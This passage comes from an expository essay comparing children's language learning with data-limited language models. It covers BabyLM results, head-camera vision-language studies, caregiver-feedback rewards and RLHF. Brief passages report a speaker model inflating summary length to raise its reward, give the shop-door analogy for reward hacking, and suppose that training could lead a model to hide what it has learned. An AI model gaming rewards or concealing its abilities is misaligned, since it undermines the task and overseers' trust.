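The challenge's main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model is correct if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. Bazin and colleagues compared results from several years. The best model scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent, and their combined answers score 96 percent. Ten times as much text raised the best score by only five points, and much of the learning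 happened within the first 10 million words.

Models do worse on the constructions that linguists cite as evidence for inborn grammar. GPT-2 scored 65 percent on a test of these after training on 10 million words. It barely beat guessing on the part about forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. By age five, children have heard about 50 million words and process sentences much as adults do.

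The training also gives models some advantages over children. Most models go through the same text several times, and the first two rounds of the challenge didn't limit the number of passes. The best model on BLiMP, GPT-BERT, also learns partly by filling in missing words using the words on both sides, whereas a listener hears only the words that come before. GPT-2, which always predicts the next word, scored 75 percent after 100 million words.

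The 2026 round allows at most ten passes through the text and combines nine measures. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, describe the public leaderboard for 10 million words as it stood on 8 September. An AI research system had developed the top model by itself, and that model scored 42.25 overall. This isn't a percentage of English mastered, because it averages very different things, including how well the model's surprisal predicts people's reading times. The separate scores of ten leading entries are more informative:

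| What the test asks | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Which sentence is grammatical (BLiMP) | 67 to 73 |
| Where an object is after someone has moved it | 17 to 29 |
| Which everyday physical action makes sense | 36 to 41 (guessing gives 37.5) |

The grammar scores are lower than GPT-BERT's, perhaps because entrants now have less freedom to reuse text and must also do well on eight other measures. The best score on English BLiMP in the track that allows 100 million words was 80.75 percent in early May, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), a model with 360 million parameters trained on this year's 10 million words scored about 70 percent on BLiMP but only 50.4 percent on a test of elementary world knowledge, where guessing would score 50.

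A network trained on only as many words as a child hears, then, learns a good deal of grammar but very little about the physical world. A toddler who watches her mother move the keys from a drawer to a box will look for them in the box. Sight could explain the difference, but so could inborn knowledge of objects.

### Is speech to children better training text?

The evidence is mixed on whether models learn more from transcripts of adults talking to children than from an encyclopedia. They should if children learn efficiently because adults talk to them in short, repetitive sentences. Bazin and colleagues cite one comparison in which GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score whether it trained on Wikipedia or on CHILDES, the main archive of conversations with children. Only about 10 percent of GPT-BERT's training text was child-directed speech, and the model that won the 10-million-word track in 2025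 trained on none.

*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) summarizes other comparisons. In one, models trained only on child-directed speech did slightly worse than other models on a grammar test that used words familiar to children, and far worse at judging which words are similar in meaning. In another, which covered five languages, models trained on child-directed speech in an order inspired by children's development beat models trained on Wikipedia by more than 10 percent on grammar. In a third, books from Project Gutenberg were generally better for learning grammar, while child-directed speech was moderately better on some tests of individual words.

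None of this shows that such speech is useless to children. The transcripts leave out what the child could see and the speaker's tone of voice. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may be sensitive to cues the models can't detect, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker. There is also too little of this speech to test larger models. *Baby Scale* (2026) puts the English part of CHILDES at only about 29 million words.

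### How children speed up

Children also differ from text-only models in how their learning changes with experience. In Frank's August 2026 model of word learning, the odds that a child says a word are proportional to her age raised to the power κ. The exponent κ was above 10 in all five datasets on children but near 1 for networks.

Between 12 and 15 months, a child's age increases by a factor of 1.25, so the odds that she says a given word increase by 1.25 to the power κ. If κ is 1, they rise 1.25-fold. If κ is 11, they rise about 11.6-fold. Take a word that 2 percent of children say at 12 months, and ignore the differences between children:

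| Age | Chance of saying the word if κ = 1 | Chance if κ = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2% | 2% |
| 15 months | 2.5% | 19% |
| 18 months | 3% | 64% |
| 24 months | 4% | 98% |

When Frank fixed κ at 1 and fitted the model to the children's data, the model predicted that children would learn the checklist words at ages ranging from 5 months to 21 years. The children in the data were 8 to 36 months old.

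Frank checked several ways in which the result could be misleading. Adults might talk more to older children, but in four sets of recordings the amount of talk hardly changed with age. The choice of words on the checklists might matter, but analyzing only the easier or only the harder half gave similar values of κ. Frank also used five checklists from each of 371 Norwegian children to predict the next one, and a model with acceleration predicted better than one without it for 92 percent of the children. The difference between children and networks remained when Frank fitted the same kind of curve to both, with typical values of κ between 6 and 10 for children and 1.16 for networks.

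A harder problem is that the parents used checklists to report which words their children said. A child may understand a word for months before she can pronounce it. If her pronunciation improves quickly, she may start saying many such words at once, and it will look as though she has suddenly become better at learning them. Frank acknowledges that the checklists partly measure the ability to speak, and recommends testing children's vocabulary directly.

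If the acceleration is real, better memory and faster processing may partly explain it. Children also get better at using the words they know to learn others. Putting simpler text first doesn't seem to make models learn faster, so Frank doubts that the order of children's input explains the acceleration. But Frank's networks learned only from transcripts, and networks that also received visual input might behave more like children.

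### How a network learns from a head camera

Researchers test this by training vision-language models, networks that relate images to words, on recordings from small cameras attached to children's heads. Most of these models have a contrastive objective, meaning they learn to tell real pairs of images and utterances from mismatched ones.

In the version that Frank and colleagues used in October 2026, software transcribes the speech and pairs each utterance with the video frame from the middle of it. The network's vision encoder turns 16 regions of the frame into lists of numbers. Each word has a list of 512 numbers, and the list for an utterance is the average of the lists for its words. Averaging loses the word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same list. The network's alignment layer converts the lists for the image regions so that they can be compared with the lists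 for words. The score *s* for an utterance and a frame is high if the utterance's list is similar to the list for at least one region.

The network learns from batches of 256 pairs. It compares each utterance *u* with all 256 frames and turns the scores into probabilities. Its error is the surprisal of the frame *f* that really went with the utterance:

error = −log₂ [ exp *s*(*u*, *f*) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*u*, *f*ⱼ) ]

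The sum runs over all the frames in the batch. Random guessing among 256 frames would give an error of 8 bits. Suppose instead that there are only three frames, and "There's the ball" scores 2 with the correct frame, 1 with a frame showing a dog and 0 with one showing a bath. The correct frame then has a probability of 67 percent, and the error is 0.59 bits. If training raises its score to 2.2, the probability rises to 71 percent and the error falls to 0.50 bits. The network also does the reverse, choosing the right utterance for each frame.

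Over many batches, the list for "ball" becomes more like the lists for image regions that contain balls. It doesn't become more like the lists for tables, even if a table is usually in view when someone says "ball", because tables are just as common in the mismatched frames. Dividing by chance had much the same effect for the child who might have thought that "cup" meant "table". The contrastive objective is therefore a form of cross-situational learning that uses no information about where the speaker is looking or what she wants.

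### From one child to 48

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a contrastive model on about 60 hours of video from a single child, roughly 1.5 percent of a year's waking time. The model learned to match words with images from the child's own video and, less accurately, with photographs of objects it had never seen. This was good evidence that cross-situational learning can work for some words in real scenes, which critics had argued were too cluttered for it. In a 2026 paper, Vong and Brenden Lake tested how robust the result was by adding data from two more children. According to Frank and colleagues, the method worked again, but its accuracy varied between datasets.

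Frank and colleagues used much more video, 2,441 hours from 48 children, which gave them about 1.7 million pairs of frames and utterances. They tested whether the models could match a word to the right photograph out of four, using words for 60 common objects. Guessing would score 25 percent, and their best model scored 81.6 percent.

This model's vision encoder had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet images. Other models' encoders learned only from the children's video. With enough data, these models clearly beat guessing, but they did far worse than the models with internet-trained vision and about as well as the models in Vong and Lake's study.

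The internet-trained encoders still gave better results when Frank and colleagues tested the models on frames from children's videos, so the use of internet photographs in the original test does not seem to explain their advantage. Both kinds of encoder could also sort those photographs into categories almost perfectly. The children's footage thus seems to be enough for recognizing a ball in a clean photograph, but not for picking it out of a messy room while learning what it is called.

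Whether sight closes the data gap depends on where the ability to see comes from. The best model learned from few words partly because its vision encoder had already learned from 1.7 billion images. At one frame per second, the children's cameras would need about 118 years of waking time to record as many. Children don't need that many images, perhaps because evolution has prepared their visual systems or because they learn by moving around and handling things. Frank and colleagues leave open how much of their visual ability children inherit and how much they learn. If children inherit much of it, the result supports both Frank's first explanation, that children start with more, and the idea that they learn from what they see.

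### The moments when people talk about what is in view

Frank and colleagues then asked which of the 1.7 million pairs the models were learning from. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AI model that rated the pairs, judged that the utterance referred to something visible in only about 10 percent of them. The speaker named the thing in only 7 percent, and most of the other references were remarks like "Look at that!"

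Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, had measured alignment differently, using earlier recordings from 19 children in the same project. They used CLIP, a contrastive model trained on images and captions from the internet, to score how well each utterance matched the frames recorded as it was spoken. On average, 12.6 percent of utterances, such as "There's your green chair," scored high enough to count as highly aligned. Utterances like "When we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows" did not.

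To check these scores, Tan and colleagues asked 80 adults to match utterances with frames. The adults were more accurate on pairs with higher scores, so the scores measure something that people can see. But the method makes mistakes. For example, it gave a high score to "Should I get you a fork?" in a kitchen with no fork in view. When a parent read a book aloud, the printed words in the picture matched the speech exactly, which may have raised the score even though an infant couldn't read them.

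In some families, speech was highly aligned about 16 percent of the time, and in others only about 8 percent. If both kinds of family talk the same amount, a child in an 8 percent family needs about two years to hear as many aligned utterances as a child in a 16 percent family hears in one. Frank and colleagues cite evidence that children with more aligned input tend to learn words faster.

Although only a small share of utterances is aligned, the total is large. Frank and colleagues assume that children hear 697 utterances an hour for 4,000 hours a year. If 10 percent are aligned, a child hears about 280,000 aligned utterances a year, or more than 750 a day. This estimate may be too high, since parents probably tend to record when people are talking, but even half as many would give a child plenty of chances to learn a word like "cup".

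These utterances carried most of the useful information. Frank and colleagues' best model scored 88.8 percent when trained only on the aligned pairs and 81.6 percent when trained on all the data. When they removed the aligned pairs and kept the other 90 percent, accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy rose slightly when they instead removed an equal number of unaligned pairs with similar lengths and nouns, so having less data did not cause the drop.

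The unaligned utterances did help the models learn which words are related. Frank and colleagues compared the words that their models treated as similar with those that adults consider related. Models trained on everything matched the adults' judgments more closely than models trained only on the aligned pairs. A simple model that learned only from which words occurred in the same utterances matched them even more closely, with a correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.31 for the best vision-language model. Hearing people talk about spoons therefore seems to be a better way to learn that spoons go with soup than seeing spoons is, although seeing them does help a learner connect them with the word "spoon".

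### Why other models stayed near chance

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) had much less success with an earlier release of the same children's recordings. Their contrastive model scored 53.6 percent on a test where guessing gives 50. Another model, trained to produce the words that went with an image, scored 50.5 percent. Frank and Tan worked on both this study and the October one, so the results don't come from competing research groups.

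| | Frank and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Children's video | 2,441 hours | 863 hours |
| Vision encoder learned from | Internet images, or the children's video | The children's video only |
| What the training changed | Words and the alignment layer | Both the vision and the language encoders |
| Test | Names of 60 common objects | Nouns, adjectives and sentences, including rare words |
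| Choices | Four | Two |
| Best overall score | 81.6% | 53.6% |

The tests have different chance levels, so we can't compare the scores directly. If we assume that models guess at random on the items they can't solve, the best model in the October study solved about 75 percent of the items and Lin and colleagues' contrastive model about 7 percent.

The vision encoder is probably the main reason. Frank and colleagues' own models did much worse when the encoder was trained only on children's video, but they still scored clearly above chance, so the encoder can't be the whole explanation. Lin and colleagues had about a third as much video and chose test words of every frequency. Their test also included sentences, which are hard to learn from so little data, though the contrastive model did no better on single words. The training method may also have mattered. Frank and colleagues kept the vision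 encoder fixed, so the network only had to learn to match words to visual features it already had. Lin and colleagues' contrastive model had to keep improving its vision and language while learning to connect them.

Lin and colleagues themselves blame poor alignment. They trained the same kinds of models on photographs with captions, and the contrastive one scored 66.5 percent. They then deliberately gave some of the photographs the wrong captions:

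| Captions shuffled | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.5% |
| 25% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 64.6% |
| 75% | 61.2% |
| All | 48.8% |

This experiment shows that alignment matters, because the photographs and captions stayed the same and only their pairing changed. But it also suggests that children's video has other problems besides poor alignment. Even with three quarters of the captions shuffled, the model kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing and did much better than the one trained on children's video. The video is less well aligned than the shuffled captions, but it is also messier, and its utterances are half as long. Speech that doesn't match the scene may also mislead a learner more than a random caption would. A parent who says "Should I get you a fork?" in the kitchen will often be near plates and spoons, and may say it there every day, so a learner might connect "fork" with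 those objects instead.

### Sight without acceleration

Frank and colleagues also compared their models' progress with that of children, assuming children get 4,000 hours of input a year. They used parents' reports of which words their children knew to estimate how children would do on the photograph test. At 12 months, children know few of these words, even though they have already had more hours of experience than the video contains. The best model did much better with less experience, so one-year-olds learn these nouns more slowly than the model does, at least if we don't count the 1.7 billion images. Children catch up rapidly in their second year, while the model improves much more gradually.

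On a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, also with four choices, the best model scored only 48 percent, and children again improved much faster. The comparison is only approximate, because the models went through the same data 20 times in random order. Their vision encoders also didn't develop as they learned, and developing vision might be one reason children's learning accelerates. But Frank and colleagues showed that connecting words with sights isn't enough by itself to produce that acceleration.

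Sight doesn't help much with grammar either. Lin and colleagues tested the language parts of their models before and after training them together with children's video. The contrastive model's score on language tests fell from 72.4 to 71.4 percent, and the other model's from 58.8 to 54.6. Entrants in the 2025 BabyLM challenge also found that models trained with images did worse on language-only tests, according to an abstract in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop*. Better ways of combining images and words might help, but so far sight has mainly helped networks learn which things words name.

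### What the camera studies imply for joint attention

The best model learned most of the 60 object names without information about what the speaker was attending to. This supports Smith and Yu's view that repeated pairing can teach a learner a lot, at least when the words are common nouns and the learner has good vision. But training on the aligned pairs alone gave better results with a tenth of the data, so knowing when someone is talking about something in view helps a great deal. Joint attention could give children that information.

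The models in the October study got this information from Gemini, which had already learned what "cup" means. A child still learning the word can't use its meaning to decide which utterances to learn from. Gemini also labelled only whether the object was visible, not whether anyone was looking at it. The gain from 81.6 to 88.8 percent therefore shows how useful good selection would be, but not how well a child could select using gaze and pointing. Researchers could test this by choosing utterances using only the parent's gaze and gestures, then checking whether a model learns more from them than from the same number chosen at random. Lin and colleagues did not test joint attention, but they list it among the things their models may be missing, along with better ways to track what people refer to over time and to connect words with actions.

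Children might also learn faster as they get better at telling which utterances are about what they can see. Frank and colleagues mention improving social inference as one possible cause of the acceleration, but Frank's formula suggests that better selection could explain only a small part of it. A child who became ten times as good at extracting useful information from speech would multiply her odds of knowing a word by ten. Between 12 and 24 months, a κ of 11 multiplies the odds by about 2,000, while a κ of 1 doubles them. Matching the children's data therefore takes an extra factor of about 1,000, and the tenfold improvement would provide only a factor of ten.

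## Does interaction with a partner help machines learn language?

The networks trained on children's head-camera video received much of what a child sees and hears, but they received no replies. A baby who babbles at her mother may get a smile, and a toddler who asks for a spoon may get the spoon or a puzzled "What?" If such replies help children learn, their absence might be one reason networks need so much more language than children do.

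### What replies do for a child

Replies can affect how infants babble before they know any words. In 2003, Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West brought 30 infants of about eight months into a playroom with their mothers. Through headphones, the researchers told each mother when to smile at, move closer to and touch her infant. Half of the mothers got the signal just after their infant made a sound. The others got it on a schedule copied from another pair, so their infants received as much affection, but at moments unrelated to their own babbling. Only the infants who got well-timed responses started making more mature, syllable-like sounds. The mothers had responded without speaking, so the infants weren't copying them.

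Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade repeated the procedure in 2008 with 60 infants aged nine and a half months, and this time the mothers spoke. Some said single vowels and others said simple words. When the mothers' speech followed the infants' babbling, the infants began to use the same sound pattern, often with different consonants. Infants who heard such speech at unrelated moments didn't change their babbling. These experiments show that timing matters for learning sound patterns. An infant can benefit just by noticing that her sounds make something happen, without working out what her mother means.

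Older children get more informative replies. If a boy says "He falled", his father may say "Yes, he fell", which psychologists call a recast. The father may instead ask "Who did?", which signals that something was unclear but not what, or he may just say "Okay".

### Does correction teach grammar?

In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that parents' approval depended on whether a child's sentence was true, and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical. When a girl said of her mother "He a girl", the mother answered "That's right." Nativists took this as evidence that children must already know a good deal of grammar, since nobody tells them which sentences are wrong.

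Other researchers then found subtler differences in how parents reply. In a 1984 study, mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 20 percent of their children's ungrammatical sentences and 12 percent of the grammatical ones. A repetition is therefore only weak evidence of a mistake. If a girl has no idea whether her sentence was grammatical, hearing her mother repeat it should raise her estimate that it was wrong from 50 percent to 20 / (20 + 12), or 62.5 percent. Gary Marcus calculated in 1993 that a child would have to say the same wrong sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure from such replies that it was wrong, and she still wouldn't know which part was wrong.

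A recast is more useful because it puts the right form next to the wrong one. Matthew Saxton taught 36 five-year-olds invented verbs with irregular past tenses. The children used the right form more often when an adult had said it in response to their mistake than when they had simply heard it. But Saxton and colleagues later followed 12 two-year-olds at home for 12 weeks, and corrections were associated with later improvement for only three of 13 kinds of error.

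Correction therefore seems to help with some forms. It is harder to show that children need it, because they all also hear plenty of correct sentences, and children in places where adults rarely talk to them still learn to speak. Researchers also can't give a child only one kind of reply for years, as they can with a network.

### Rewards for grammatical speech

Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, compared several kinds of caregiver reply. They trained small GPT-2-style networks on up to 10 million words that adults had said to children. In place of a live adult, they used other networks, trained on real conversations to predict how an adult would respond to what a child said. When the learner produced an utterance, one of these predictors estimated the adult's response, and the estimate served as the learner's reward. The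 researchers compared the rewarded learner with the same learner before it had received any rewards.

The table shows how each reward changed the probability that an automatic grammar checker accepted what the learner said, in percentage points:

| What earned a higher reward | Learner trained on 1 million words | Learner trained on 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Adult likely to reuse the sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
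| Adult unlikely to ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Adult likely to say "okay" or "yeah" | +1.7 (not reliable) | +1.7 (not reliable) |
| Adult likely to respond warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Adult likely to stay close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

An adult who answers "I eat" with "Mommy eats too" is reusing the child's sentence structure. Adults do this more after well-formed sentences, so they can reward good grammar without intending to teach it. The last reward did harm. Liu and colleagues suggest that adults stay especially close to a child's meaning when they reword a faulty sentence, so rewarding that closeness may have encouraged the faults.

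None of these rewards reliably improved the networks' scores on BLiMP, or on Zorro, a similar test limited to words that occur in conversations with children. The networks may have learned to produce more of the kinds of sentence they could already get right. After training with the most successful reward, one network produced "you are a good boy", but also "we are a good boy". An idealized reward did raise the test scores, but Liu and colleagues had trained it on sentence pairs from those same tests, so this result shows that the method can work when the reward has been trained on the answers.

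Rewarding a model for being understood might work better than rewarding it for a predicted reply. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game for two networks. The speaker reads a passage and summarizes it. The listener, which is already trained on English and doesn't change during the speaker's training, answers a question about the passage using only the summary. The closer its answer is to the correct one, the higher the speaker's reward.

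Before training a speaker, the researchers checked whether this reward contained information about grammar. The listener answered worse when they scrambled the words of a passage, but removing short common words such as "the" made little difference. They then used the reward to train a speaker that had learned from only 70 million tokens of text. Its reward never rose in any of four runs, and its summaries soon turned into nonsense.

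A speaker with far more pre-training did learn to earn higher rewards, partly by making its summaries longer. They grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70 percent of it. To prevent this, Stöpler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length:

score = (1 − λ) × accuracy of the answer − λ × (length of summary / length of passage)

Suppose λ is 0.5. A grammatical summary that is half as long as the passage and leads to an accuracy of 0.8 scores 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. A summary in clipped phrases that is a fifth as long as the passage and leads to an accuracy of 0.6 gets a higher score, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. With a strong length penalty, the speaker started leaving out small words, much as a two-year-old does, and got worse at judging which sentences were acceptable. Grammar didn't improve under any version of the reward. Training lasted only 240 steps, and the speaker had scored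 near chance on BLiMP beforehand, so a longer run or a better speaker might do more.

### Faster word learning

The clearest benefit of a partner so far is that networks learn words faster. In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) used an untrained GPT-2 as the student and a fully trained GPT-2 as the teacher. In every fourth training step, the student tried to complete a sentence from its first five tokens, and the teacher completed the same sentence as a demonstration. The other steps were ordinary text prediction.

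The reward depended on the student's "age", measured in training steps. Another network estimated the step at which a student would normally produce text as good as the student's. Text typical of step 5,000 earned a positive reward if the student produced it at step 500, but a negative one at step 50,000. Similarly, parents celebrate a baby's first "ba" but worry if a three-year-old says nothing else.

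Ma and colleagues measured how many steps it took for the surprisal of common words to fall halfway from its highest to its lowest level. These are the results for the BabyLM text:

| What the student learned from | Approximate steps |
|---|---|
| Text only | 870 |
| Text and its own attempts | 790 |
| Text and the teacher's demonstrations | 400 |
| Text, attempts and demonstrations | 130 |

The student's own attempts helped little unless it also had demonstrations to compare them with. When the researchers kept 40 words out of the demonstrations, the student learned those words more slowly. For verbs and function words like "the", how often the student had used a word was closely related to how well it knew that word, but less so for nouns.

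The advantage didn't last to the end of training, when the students with a teacher had no larger vocabularies than those trained on text alone and did about equally well on tests of language understanding. "Learning a word" also meant predicting where it occurs in text, since the words had nothing to refer to. The teacher had trained for ten times as many steps as the student, so its demonstrations passed on some of what it had learned from text. This is a reasonable way to model a parent, since parents also know far more language than their children, but the student's step count leaves out the teacher's training, which contributed to what the student learned.

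### Better replies and better stories

Interaction should help most with conversation, and some studies find gains there. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* started with a network trained on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. The researchers then trained it to favor a child's actual reply to a caregiver over something a child had said elsewhere. This raised its accuracy on new pairs of replies from 64.3 to 68.4 percent. Training on replies written by a larger language model hardly helped, giving 64.9 percent.

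The same researchers also had the network produce its own replies and tested four rewards, including one for resembling the larger model's answer and one for a good rating from another model. All four slightly lowered its accuracy on the pairs. So the network did best when it learned from records of real children, without anyone responding to it. Neither method meaningfully improved its grammar, and every version scored between 55 and 57 percent on BLiMP.

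In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with a much larger one, Llama 3.1, as its partner. The small model had already trained on 100 million words, but when asked what it liked to do in summer, it answered "What's the matter?" In the experiment, it continued telephone conversations, and Llama 3.1 wrote a better version of each of its turns. Over five rounds, the researchers trained the small model to prefer the rewritten versions.

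The best version of the learner scored 75.7 percent on BLiMP, compared with 70.5 for the one untuned model in the results. This is a clear gain on a grammar test, but it is hard to know how much of it came from the teacher. Versions that processed longer stretches of text scored only about 56 percent after the same lessons, so the networks' design mattered more than the lessons. In ten conversations that people judged, the best version's turns were grammatical and cohesive, but it failed on word choice, relevance and overall sense.

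The title refers to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that children learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. In a second experiment, Salhan and colleagues therefore had another teacher move from simple to difficult English during training. The learner scored 75.2 percent on BLiMP with this order and 75.3 percent with the reverse order.

Stories are a harder test because the writer has to remember who is where and what has happened. In *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), a small GPT-2 continued a fairy-tale opening, and Llama 3.1 rated each story for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward was these ratings plus a bonus for length. For a model first trained on 900 million words of text, counting repetitions, ratings were higher after writing 331,200 stories. Its score for tracking where objects were also rose, from 30.3 to 33.1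 percent. Most of its other scores, including grammar, hardly changed.

Mayer Martins and colleagues calculate that a million words of this feedback improved a learner's stories as much as 410 million more words of ordinary training. That million seems to consist mainly of the ratings, at three per story. It leaves out the stories the learner wrote, which could be up to 100 tokens long and so might add as many as 33 million tokens. The same model gave the rewards and the final ratings, so some of the gain may be specific to that model's ratings. A learner trained on only 20 million words before the feedback wrote longer stories afterwards, but their ratings stayed near zero.

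### The result of an open competition

These studies used different learners and tests, so a competition with shared rules gives a fairer comparison with text-only training. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a new track in which small models could learn from a larger teacher's feedback. The organizers trained an example model by rewarding it for completing stories as the teacher would. According to Mayer Martins and colleagues, this model did slightly worse on BLiMP than a model trained only on text.

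Charpentier and colleagues report that some entries in the interaction track beat the best methods of earlier years, but text-only methods had improved too. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no interactive entry beat the models in the 100-million-word text track. There were also too few entries to justify a separate interaction track, so the organizers merged it into the others for 2026. Entrants may still use a teacher. Everything the teacher writes for the learner counts towards the word limit, and the learner's own output counts towards the limit on total training. The text the teacher learned from does not count.

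The competition shows that nobody has yet found a kind of feedback that beats good training on text at this scale. It is weaker evidence about whether children need a partner, because the teachers only exchanged text or scores with the learners, without pointing at anything, and the learners had nothing they wanted.

### Agents that name what they see

Some researchers do give machines a shared scene. *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* (Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) describes two experiments in which computer agents learn by playing language games. The agents keep a list of constructions instead of predicting text. Each construction pairs a form with a meaning and has a score between 0 and 1 for how well it has worked.

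In one experiment, ten agents start without any words. Two of them see the same three to ten objects, such as cubes and balls of various sizes and colors. Each receives 20 measurements of each object, including its area, color and number of corners. The program assigns one of the two, the speaker, an object to talk about without revealing it to the other.

Suppose the object is a small ball, and the speaker has no word that would single it out, so it makes one up, "demoxu". The listener signals that it doesn't know the word, and the speaker points to the ball. The listener then adds "demoxu" to its list with a score of 0.5 and the ball's 20 measurements as a provisional meaning. Like the child who sees a whisk and hears its name, the listener can't yet tell which features matter.

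The next time it hears "demoxu", it compares every object in view with this meaning:

similarity = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ exp(−|*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ| / *σ*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the object's value on measurement *i*, *μ*ᵢ is the typical value for the word, *σ*ᵢ is the usual variation, and *w*ᵢ is the importance of that measurement, with all the importances adding up to 1. For example, if size has an importance of 0.8 and color has 0.2, an object of exactly the right size whose color is two *σ* from typical gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.135 ≈ 0.83. An object of exactly the right color whose size is two *σ* from typical gets only 0.31, so the listener points to the first object.

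If the listener chooses the object the speaker meant, both agents raise the word's score by 0.1, lower the scores of rival words, and give more importance to the features that set the object apart. If the listener is wrong, the speaker points to the right object, both agents lower the word's score, and the listener shifts its meaning for the word towards that object. In one run, an agent's meaning for "demoxu" came to depend only on three measurements of area, and the agent used the word for small balls 73 percent of the time.

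After 50,000 games, the agents succeeded about nine times in ten. After a million games, or about 200,000 per agent, they succeeded in 99.65 percent of games with new scenes, using about 47 words each. The method also worked when the "objects" were chemical analyses of wine or records of credit card payments. This range is impressive, but it also suggests that the agents are sorting lists of numbers and that their success depends little on seeing as a child does.

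In the other experiment, a tutor teaches the learner English grammar by asking questions about scenes. When the learner can't answer a question such as "How many blocks are there?", the tutor tells it "four". The learner then searches for a series of steps that would give this answer, such as finding the objects, keeping only the cubes, and counting them. It stores the whole question with those steps as its meaning. Later it fails to understand "How many spheres are there?", hears "three", and finds steps that differ only in keeping the balls instead of the cubes. By comparing the two questions, it forms the construction "How many \_\_s are there?" and learns "block" and "sphere" as words that can fill the slot.

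If the first scene had also contained four red things, the learner might have wrongly taken the question to be about red things. That guess would then fail in other scenes and lose its score. After about 25,000 questions, the learner was answering almost all questions correctly.

This is close to Tomasello's account of how a child gets from "More milk" to "More \_\_", and it works with far fewer utterances than a language model needs. But Beuls and Van Eecke built in much of what Tomasello thinks a child has to develop. Their agents take turns, treat words as being about something in the scene, and always interpret pointing correctly. The learner of English starts with concepts for colors, shapes and sizes, and can already count and filter. It learns only to ask and answer questions about simple geometrical scenes.

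The experiments show that interaction can be enough for such a learner, but they don't measure how much it helps, because they didn't test a similar learner without a partner. Beuls and Van Eecke don't expect agents like these to match large language models soon.

### What human feedback does for large models

At a much larger scale, developers already train models on people's preferences between answers. In the usual method, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences. It gives each answer a number, chosen so that

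P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

An answer with a reward of 2 should beat one with a reward of 1 about 73 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards.

Training a language model on people's ratings resembles the method of Liu and colleagues, who also replaced the people with a network that predicts their reactions. It is less like talking to a parent, because a parent answers within seconds and the child can try again at once. People rate a model's answers after it has finished them, and their ratings change the model only later, mixed with thousands of others. When a user tells a chatbot "No, the blue one", the model can use the correction for the rest of the conversation, but its parameters normally stay the same unless the developer later trains on that chat.

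Raters and models also share less of a situation. Both have the text, and sometimes a picture, but they usually aren't doing anything together. An AI agent repairing a program comes closer to sharing an activity with its user, since both can inspect the files and see whether the program runs.

Caregivers adapt to the child, for instance by following her interest in a toy and later expecting more of her. In human-feedback training, the model does nearly all the adapting. Raters don't simplify their language for a weak model, and the reward model typically stays fixed while the language model is trained to score well on it. Users adapt when they reword a request that didn't work, but the user learns more from this than the model does.

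Children and language models are also rewarded for different things. A toddler who asks her father for a spoon finds out whether he understood her by whether she gets it. A language model gets a high reward for the kind of answer raters liked, even if nobody needed it. Beuls and Van Eecke compare such rewards to paying shop staff by how often the door opens, which is a good sign of a busy shop until the staff start opening the door themselves. Rewards for correct mathematics or working code are harder to earn just by pleasing someone, but they don't depend on a partner's understanding either.

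Human feedback mostly shapes how a model uses language it has already learned. GPT-3 wrote grammatical English before it was trained on any human feedback. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, though it hadn't learned more English. The usual training method also penalizes a model for moving too far from its pre-trained version. Ma and colleagues had to remove that penalty because their student model was still learning its first words.

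The small-scale studies suggest the same thing. A network can only be rewarded for what it produces, so rewards do little to improve one that produces nonsense. That is probably why feedback failed with the least experienced learners in the studies by Stöpler and colleagues and by Mayer Martins and colleagues. Feedback seems to help infants at an earlier stage, since a well-timed smile can improve their babbling months before they say a word.

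Knowing a language also includes using it well in conversation, which children spend years learning to do. A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. With feedback, it learns that someone who asks a question usually wants an answer.

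## What do language models lack that joint attention gives people?

On Tomasello's account, years of joint attention should teach a child more than grammar. She should also learn what words refer to, how to tell what another person is attending to, and how to keep track of what she and her partner both know. Researchers have tested language models on all three of these abilities. A model may do worse than people because it lacked joint attention, because it had too little experience of sights, sounds and movement, or because its developers trained it to answer in a way that hides what it has learned.

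### Rating words by sense and movement

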